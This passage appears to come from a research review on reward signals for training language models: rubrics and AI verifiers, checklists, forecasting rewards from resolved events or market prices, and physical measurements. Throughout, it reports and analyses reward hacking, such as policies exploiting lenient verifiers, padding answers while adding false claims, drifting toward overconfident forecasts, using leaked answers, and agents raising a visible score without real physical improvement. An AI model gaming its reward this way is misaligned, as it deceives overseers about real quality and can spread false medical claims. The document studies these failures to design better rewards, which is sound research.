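One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. A language model turned this answer into a rubric that requires both numbers and a reason for the smaller dose. A program could check the calculation, and whether an answer recommends 150 units is also a matter of fact. But the choice of 150 as the right dose depends on the opinion of whoever wrote the reference, and the rubric uses no record of what happened to a patient given that dose.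 A reference answer therefore brings a rubric closer to an outcome only to the extent that the answer records a fact.

Scores can also be inaccurate when a program checks the criteria. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions. One instruction asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and a program checked whether the text was in Spanish. The program gave full marks to a garbled string that mixed Spanish with fragments of other languages and code. An AI judge using the same checklist gave it zero.

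A rubric's author can also learn from real outcomes, as in Quinn and colleagues' customer-service experiment. A language model revised the judge's rubric using samples of the judge's mistakes on 85 attempts with known results. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the results of 26 other attempts. The criteria in that version included error-free use of tools and explicit confirmation that the agent had fulfilled the request.

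But scores from a rubric written from outcomes are still judgements. On the test set, the judge accepted 2 of 10 successful attempts and 6 of 52 failed ones, so J was only 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Quinn and colleagues used the rubric for evaluation, where they considered passing a failed agent worse than failing a successful one. The rubric would probably be too weak to be useful as a training reward, although ten successes are too few to measure J well.

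### Rubrics compared with plain ratings and reward models

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. One of their experiments used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested the policies on 1,000 others. Four of the conditions form a square:

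| What the judge gave | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rating from 1 to 10 after reading a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the lower row, only the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer. A rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Someone who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would credit rubrics with 12 points, although a reference answer alone adds 7.8. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as model-written rubrics based on reference answers.

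HealthBench may favour models trained with rubrics, because it also scores answers against criteria and GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing. In the main experiments, rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

The choice of criteria in the rubric mattered more than their importance labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to list. One of their published examples also words a pitfall as the mistake itself ("Does not mention the risks"), so a judge could easily reward a response for making that mistake.

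Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with learned reward models. For each instruction, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two responses, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored both from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then used direct preference optimization to train the smaller model to favour the response with the higher weighted average. In the other conditions, they chose between the two responses differently.

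| What chose the better response | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two compare its answers to more general requests with GPT-4's. Checklists were the only method that helped on all four tests, but the Skywork reward model did better on both general ones. The methods in the last two rows used the same judge, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the checklist. However, the checklist condition also used programs, and it selected training pairs by how much the two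 answers differed on a single item, which a judge's overall rating can't show.

The contribution of the programs is unclear. On FollowBench, the policy scored 73.6 with programs alone, 73.8 with the judge alone and 75.3 with both. But when Viswanathan and colleagues started from a version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, leaving out the programs raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3.

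Even with a fixed set of response pairs, some early models wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding a criterion to every checklist requiring the text to address the request directly.

### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

GRPO gives the policy far more opportunity to exploit a rubric, because the verifier scores each new kind of answer as the policy produces it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in four GRPO runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. The two runs in each subject shared the same prompts, model-written rubrics, weights and training settings, and differed only in the verifier. One used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model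 from OpenAI.

A panel of three leading models from different companies served as the reference and was not used in training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. Most of the weak verifier's mistakes were false positives.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had started crediting since the previous check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

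| Run | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share under the weak medical verifier also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

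Some of the rise may come from a lack of real progress. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few new deserved credits, so undeserved ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. HealthBench measures quality more directly. Under the weak medical verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong one, it peaked at 31.9% and was 31.6% at step 450. Training with the weak verifier therefore still improved the policy, but by less than training with the strong one.

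Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as mentioning one of two required things. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of a precise claim. Mistakes of these types can recur on any prompt. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

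The design isolates the verifier's effect unusually well, but each condition had only one run and the reference was a panel of AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on other answers. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong verifier was about as close to the experts as the panel members were. The weak verifier may not be as far behind as its agreement with the panel suggests.

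### Verifier errors and missing criteria

Even a perfect verifier can only apply the rubric it receives. After the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of judge models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

Training had nearly tripled the length of the answers. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to accuracy or things it should avoid. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a good answer much more easily than all the ways an answer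 can go wrong. As the policy met more of the content criteria, its answers made more false claims, but they also made more claims overall, and the proportion that were false barely changed.

The judges without the rubric, however, had instructions that favoured the untrained model's style. The instructions listed five qualities to rate and told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. HealthBench's physician-written criteria favoured the trained policy, although they too mostly reward content. The two kinds of judgement therefore conflict, and the experiment has no outcome, such as patients' health, that could settle the conflict. The lower rating for factual correctness is the most worrying result, since false medical claims are harmful whether or not longer answers are better.

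These comparisons separate two faults that need different repairs:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier against stronger judges, all with the rubric | Answers and criteria | Verifier errors |
| The same judges with and without the rubric | Answers and judges | Something the rubric omits or weights badly |

In the fever example, the verifier makes an error if it credits the long answer with giving urgent advice because the answer mentions doctors. If an answer meets all five criteria but also recommends an ice bath, the verifier can judge every criterion correctly and the answer will still get full marks, because of a fault in the rubric.

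To test for verifier errors, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model remove everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When the edit removed only general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content instead of general statements therefore lowered GPT-4o mini's rate by only 11 percentage points, though some edits may have left traces of that content behind. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived, and the judge credited an answer that said only that guidelines vary by region.

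Physicians wrote the criteria in this test, which came from HealthBench, but the verifier still made errors. To reduce such errors, Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and then use the lowest score. Removing the last two checks from their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, lowered the score on the harder part of HealthBench by 1.2 points.

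### Dropping criteria at random

Rubrics usually stay the same throughout training. If "well organised" appears in thousands of them, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary can earn credit for it on all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The method scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

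On average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random dropping shrinks every advantage by the same factor and does not change its sign. It also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues think this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but they present it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

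They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold score on separate benchmarks. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and benchmark | Nothing dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
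| 4 billion parameters, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with no criteria dropped, and 16.4 points with half dropped. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none on HealthBench-Hard, the only benchmark where the researchers tried it. So did giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers. The researchers ran each condition once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

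The peak scores were similar with and without dropping, so an experimenter would find little benefit when reporting each run's best checkpoint but could find a large one when reporting the last. Stopping early might work as well, but it requires a way to recognise the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, the decrease was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

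Duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, the gold score improved further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. The paper tests this on Qwen3-4B with two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three runs for each trained policy.

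| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating after reading the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Much shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the loss. Coverage also rose under grouping, so the policy probably did not do better only because it learned less. But every trained policy in the table was still far less appropriate than the untrained model.

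The fever example shows why the grouping of criteria matters. If urgent care and aspirin form one group and the other three criteria another, the short answer, which is better, scores 0.53 and the long one 0.47. If urgent care is grouped with the warning signs and the remaining criteria form the second group, the short answer scores 0 and the long one 0.53. With all five criteria in one group, both answers score 0 and the policy learns nothing. In the experiment, using a single group of criteria gave identical rewards within about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers.

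The experiment changed the judge's task as well as the formula, because the judge read each group as one text and gave it one verdict instead of checking criteria one by one. Computing the group verdicts from the judge's separate verdicts on the criteria would isolate the formula. The effect varies by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria or rating them together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In creative and other writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

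### Rubrics in a comparison of outcomes and judgements

The simplest design is to run the rubric as a third condition, alongside an outcome-grounded objective and a plain judgement, and report its results separately. This shows whether the rubric does better or worse than the other two, but not why, because it usually differs from both in its criteria, its checker and how much partial credit it gives.

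A crossed design varies these factors one at a time. An experimenter could write five requirements for a program, each checkable by a unit test that runs the code and by an AI judge that reads it. One condition would use the tests and the other the judge, with the same criteria, weights and formula. Both could then give the same range of partial credit, unlike in an ordinary comparison between a test suite and an overall rating. This is probably the cleanest use of a rubric in such an experiment, though it works only for requirements that a program can check.

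The reverse comparison keeps the checker fixed and varies the criteria. For example, the same judge could apply criteria written from a reference answer in one condition and from the prompt alone in the other, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Both designs need a final evaluation score that depends on neither the rubric nor the judge used in training.

Pooling rubric runs with either outcome runs or judgement runs can reverse the result. Suppose policies trained on tests solve 60% of new problems, policies trained on an AI judge's ratings solve 56%, and policies trained on rubrics solve 50%, with equal numbers of runs. If the experimenter counts the rubrics as outcomes because programs check some of the criteria, the outcome average falls to 55% and judgement appears better. If the rubric policies had instead solved 66% and the experimenter had counted them as judgements, the judgement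 average would be 61%, and judgement would again appear better. Results can also vary between policies trained with identical rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies reached 27.7% and 31.6% on HealthBench by step 450 with the same rubrics, so another condition that scored 30% would have beaten one and lost to the other.

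## Resolved forecasts as outcomes

Forecasting questions seem to avoid the problems of rubrics because events eventually answer them. If a policy gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut by June, the central bank's decision determines the reward, and nobody has to rate the policy's reasoning. A resolved question, one whose answer has become known, is therefore perhaps the clearest example of an outcome-grounded objective. But the reward is very noisy, because each probability is scored against a single event that either happens or doesn't.

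### Scoring a probability against one event

Most experiments of this kind base the reward on the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means stating the true chance gives the best average score.

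Suppose that the true chance is 0.7, and compare a forecast of 0.7 with one of 0.6:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 0.7 forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Score of the 0.6 forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the 0.7 forecast | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.01 |

The correct forecast scores better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average difference reaches two standard errors after roughly 340 independent questions. Halving the distance between the forecasts quadruples this number, so telling 0.7 from 0.65 takes about 1,340 questions.

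Sampling more forecasts per question does not help, because they are all scored against the same event. Suppose a policy gives four forecasts on this question, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows each forecast's advantage with only the group mean subtracted. The last column also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Average after division |
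|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

The correct forecast never gets the highest advantage on any one question, whether or not the event happens. Over many such questions it does best on average, but only if the advantages aren't divided by the spread of the scores. The four scores are further apart when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from it, and a forecast of 0.8 does better on average than the correct one.

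Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed how large this bias can get. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories with known chances and trained a minimal model to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With ordinary GRPO, the trained model chose the lowest available probability for every category with a chance below one half and the highest for every category above it. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

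*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers and derived the probability that the divided rewards favour in large groups. For a policy that gives the four forecasts above equally often, that probability is 0.81 instead of 0.70. In the paper's training runs with a 106-billion-parameter model, dividing the rewards made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same. An experimenter who compared GRPO on events with GRPO on a judge's scores could therefore conclude that training on outcomes makes a policy overconfident, when the cause was the division step in GRPO.

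In forecasting, outcome rewards are also denser than proxy rewards, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that two forecasts on the same question almost never earn the same reward, so groups of eight forecasts were large enough. But rewards based on a single event often rank the forecasts in the wrong order.

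### Policies trained on resolved questions

Most of the training questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance of the event.

In an early study, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write two different forecasts for each of about 9,400 resolved questions. They then used direct preference optimization to train each model to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. A control used the same forecasts but ranked them at random. The table gives Brier scores on 2,300 later questions.

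| Model | Untrained | Trained on random rankings | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control matters for Phi-4 because a third of its improvement also appeared with random rankings. The remaining improvement, about 0.014 for each model, is good evidence that the models learned something from the outcomes themselves.

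Ranking by closeness can reward overconfident forecasts, however. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 beats one of 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, even though its average Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.21). The results look consistent with training that encourages bolder forecasts. The trained DeepSeek model had Brier scores below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and scores above 0.5 slightly more often than before.

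Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, moved to reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. They gave the DeepSeek model news headlines from before each forecast date and trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then on a larger set that added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

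| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax (another algorithm), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed a little over a third of the gap between the untrained model and the market price. In the larger runs, the reward depended on more than the outcome. Training without guardrails had produced gibberish and text that switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added a scorer that deducted reward for these and for missing explanations. The scorer could also add reward for a good explanation, so the outcome condition included a judgement of the explanation's quality.

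In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the policy gather its own evidence with up to three web searches per question. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 questions with a Brier reward and tested it on 265 later questions. The trained model scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.273 and 0.286 for three other commercial models. All the models had the same tools and no access to the market price.

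The lead over Opus is too small to distinguish from noise. Even if the two models' forecasts typically differed by only 0.1, the standard error of the lead on 265 questions would be about 0.006. A constant answer of 50% would also have beaten every model in the comparison. Afifi and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189. Training had clearer effects on the policy's calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and on how often it submitted an answer, which rose from 79% to almost every time.

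Asking for forecasts on several dates gets more training from each event. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way. Their policy's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, but only to 0.668 with one date per event. These scores are higher than the ones above because they add up the errors for all possible answers. The extra dates gave the policy more varied evidence, but the number of independent outcomes was still 1,028.

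When the trained and untrained versions of the policy were given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. The articles found by the trained version improved any reader's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training had therefore mostly improved how the policy turned evidence into probabilities. With no articles, the trained version still scored 0.035 better, and part of that may come from learning how often questions of a certain type resolve to yes.

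Such base rates can add many points to a forecaster's score. Mantic's test questions came from a tournament in which forecasting 50% on every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of questions had resolved to yes, and forecasting that figure on every test question would have earned 22.3. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the score of an open model from OpenAI from 38.6 to 45.8. A constant base-rate forecast is a useful baseline for any outcome-trained forecaster.

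### Who decides what happened

Someone still has to decide whether an event satisfies the wording of the question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a market on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The rules counted missiles that hit the other side's territory, excluded intercepted ones, and relied on "a consensus of credible reporting". A language model summarising the news described exchanges of fire on the day of the ceasefire and concluded that the answer must be yes. Given this summary, Levy's policy answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. Anyone who applied the rules as loosely as the summarising model would have recorded the outcome as yes instead of no.

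As in other tasks, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. If resolvers got 2% of questions wrong at random, events with a true chance of 70% would still resolve to yes 69.2% of the time. If resolvers relied on headlines, the policy would learn to forecast what headlines report instead of what happens. In their self-play study, Turtel and colleagues excluded questions with ambiguous resolutions, which makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the questions where interpretation matters most.

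Models increasingly write the forecasting questions used in training. A language model wrote Mantic's training questions, and an automated system produced the questions and answers in Turtel and colleagues' larger set. *Curating the Future* found that training on model-written questions about the news lowered performance until the researchers filtered them carefully. Errors in such questions could make outcome-based training look worse than it is.

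*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on questions without firm criteria, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. A model could estimate the answer at a later date, and that estimate would serve as the training label. The model would know more than the forecaster did, but the label would be an AI judge's opinion.

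### Information from after the forecast

Another risk of training on resolved questions is that the policy may already have the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the material supplied with a question contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the model saw the outcome in its original training data. In both cases, the reward favours looking up or remembering the answer over forecasting it.

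The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. If a data set of resolved questions collected in 2025 includes "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?", the answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no before 2030. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data. They also trained on each question only once, because the policy learned the outcomes themselves on a second pass.

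Afifi and colleagues filtered web pages in three stages: they blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had the language model Claude Haiku decide whether to keep each remaining result. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labelled cases, while the four alternatives mostly discarded valid evidence. The reward comes from events, but a model's judgement helps determine what information about them the policy sees.

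### The market price as a reward

Training on a market price avoids the wait for an outcome and most of the leakage, because the price is available while the question is still open. The price is also a much less noisy target than the outcome. If it is 68 cents, a forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.0064, however the question resolves. But the price is the traders' collective judgement, so matching it is a proxy objective, and the policy learns their mistakes along with their knowledge.

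*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that replacing an outcome with a less noisy quantity that has the same expected value preserves the ranking of forecasts and makes the comparison more precise. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) states a similar condition for scoring forecasts against a crowd's estimate. The case for using prices as proxies therefore depends on how close they are to the true probabilities, which nobody can observe directly.

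Lee and colleagues argue that whether market prices or outcomes make better labels depends on how many similar events there are. Suppose a type of event has a true chance of 0.7, and the market always prices it at 0.65. A policy that learns the price has an average Brier score 0.05², or 0.0025, worse than one that learns the true chance. For a policy that learns the average result of n past events, the gap is about 0.21 / n. The price is therefore the better label when there are fewer than 84 events, and outcomes are better when there are more. Quarterly company results could easily reach that number, but presidential elections are too rare.

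They also point out that a policy trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Some evidence suggests that forecasters trained on event outcomes can add information that market prices lack. In simulated betting on questions priced between 40% and 60%, Turtel and colleagues' policy won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (95% interval 8.0 to 15.7). The untrained model also made a smaller profit across all the questions, so not all of the policy's advantage over the market came from training.

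Levy's thesis comes closest to comparing the two rewards. Its first experiment was a simulation using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned more reward the closer it came to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a single yes or no from it, and used that as the target. A third condition rewarded only the format. After 512 problems, the policy gave the original answer about 75% of the time in the first condition, 65% in the second and 67.5% in the third, so training on single random outcomes did no better than rewarding format alone.

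We might expect this from how the Brier score is calculated when there are so few questions. It is weaker evidence about outcomes in general, particularly because Levy used GRPO with division by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this choice and says it weakens the results for outcomes.

Levy trained small models on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions, and they came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Models trained on events instead ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy concludes that prices work better, but the results don't show which reward produces better forecasts of events. The two sets of runs also used different questions and sources of information, and Levy judged the price-trained models by how closely they matched the price, which is what they were rewarded for.

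Experiments with people have also given mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one in which scoring people's forecasts against an estimate of the crowd's view improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did. In another, on the box-office revenue of Australian films, people forecast much more accurately when scored on the true result than when rewarded for closeness to the median answer. However, the two conditions used different questions, and it is unclear how well participants understood the median-based reward.

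### An AI judge as the reward

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, reject outcomes as a reward because a prediction can turn out right through luck rather than good reasoning. They checked 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 Polymarket questions and found that the agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. This may mean that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning, or equally that the errors had little effect on accuracy, and 30 events are too few to tell which.

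A 35-billion-parameter model learned first from example runs and then from scores given by an AI judge that never saw the outcome. The judge scored each stage of the model's research on the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes carried forward. The table gives Brier scores computed against real events.

| Stage of training | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
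|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After example runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After the judge's rewards, with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After the judge's rewards, with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

The drop from 0.192 to 0.151 is large enough to suggest that a proxy objective can improve real forecasts. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the judge's rewards, and the rest could be chance. How often the judge gave rewards may also have mattered. When it gave one score for a whole attempt instead of one per stage, PPO left the ForecastBench score at 0.197. But that policy had not first learned from example runs, so reward frequency was not the only difference between the two versions.

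The main results include no policy trained on outcomes, so they do not show whether the judge's rewards worked better than outcome rewards. No published experiment seems to have trained separate copies of one policy on the same questions, one on events, one on prices and one on a judge's scores. This would require resolved questions with archived prices, and the experimenter would have to hide those prices from the policy in every condition. Afifi and colleagues found that access to the price improved Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured. The final test should score forecasts against later events rather than against the price or the judge's scores.

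## Physical measurements and completed experiments as outcomes

The result of a laboratory experiment reaches an AI system only through instruments and software. Suppose a system controls a robot that has to bring a solution to a pH of 5. An electrode produces a voltage, and calibration against solutions of known pH turns that voltage into a reading. Software might then average the readings from the last ten seconds, and a formula turns the average into a score, such as the negative of its distance from 5.

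Each of these steps can turn the measurement into a proxy. In a badly mixed beaker, the electrode measures only the liquid around it, so a policy could earn reward by pouring acid near the electrode. The averaging may start before the reading settles. The formula ignores the volume of the solution, so a beaker with far too much water in it can still get full marks. Calibration errors are harder to notice. Here the meter reads 0.3 too low:

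| True pH | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.3 |

The policy would learn to make solutions with a pH of 5.3, and the meter would show the target pH every time. If the goal were instead the highest possible pH and the reward were the reading itself, the meter's constant error would do no harm, because it cancels under GRPO.

### Optical experiments with a withheld reference

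In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a score based on physical observations rises without any physical improvement. They gave language-model agents three optical tasks. In beam shaping, the agent adjusts a mask to form a pattern of light. In structured-light reconstruction, it projects patterns onto an object and works out the object's shape from camera images. In interferometry, it reconstructs the phase of a light wave from the fringes that overlapping beams produce. At each step the agent chooses, combines or writes an operation, such as projecting another pattern, within a fixed budget.

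The researchers kept three quantities apart:

- The visible score is a single number calculated from the observations.
- The diagnostic residuals are several numbers, also calculated from the observations, and each measures the departure from one physical condition, such as light falling outside the intended region.
- Physical performance comes from comparing the result with a withheld reference, such as the object's true heights. The agent never receives it.

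Some agents received only the score, and others also received the residuals. The instruction was either to choose the next valid operation or to raise the score immediately. The table gives the share of decisions in which the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance while physical performance did not.

| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
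| Give priority to raising the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The analysis covered 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems. The score was still a proxy, even though no person or AI judge produced it, because its formula left out conditions that matter. In beam shaping, the score could rise while light leaked out of the target region. In structured-light reconstruction, coverage could grow without adding valid depth measurements. Such cases were rarer in interferometry, where a better fit to the recorded light usually came with a better phase reconstruction.

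To audit how far the score could mislead an agent, the researchers ran the agent's choice and five alternatives from the same starting state at selected decisions. In structured-light reconstruction, agents with only the score picked the physically best operation 2% of the time, compared with 17% expected from random choice. With residuals, they picked it 34% of the time. This part of the audit covered only three blocks of problems.

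### A control with meaningless channels

The residuals made the agents' feedback longer as well as more relevant, and length alone might change how a language model behaves. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave some agents synthetic channels. These matched the residuals in number, in how often they changed and in the distribution of their values, but were unrelated to the current state of the experiment, so a high value did not indicate a light leak.

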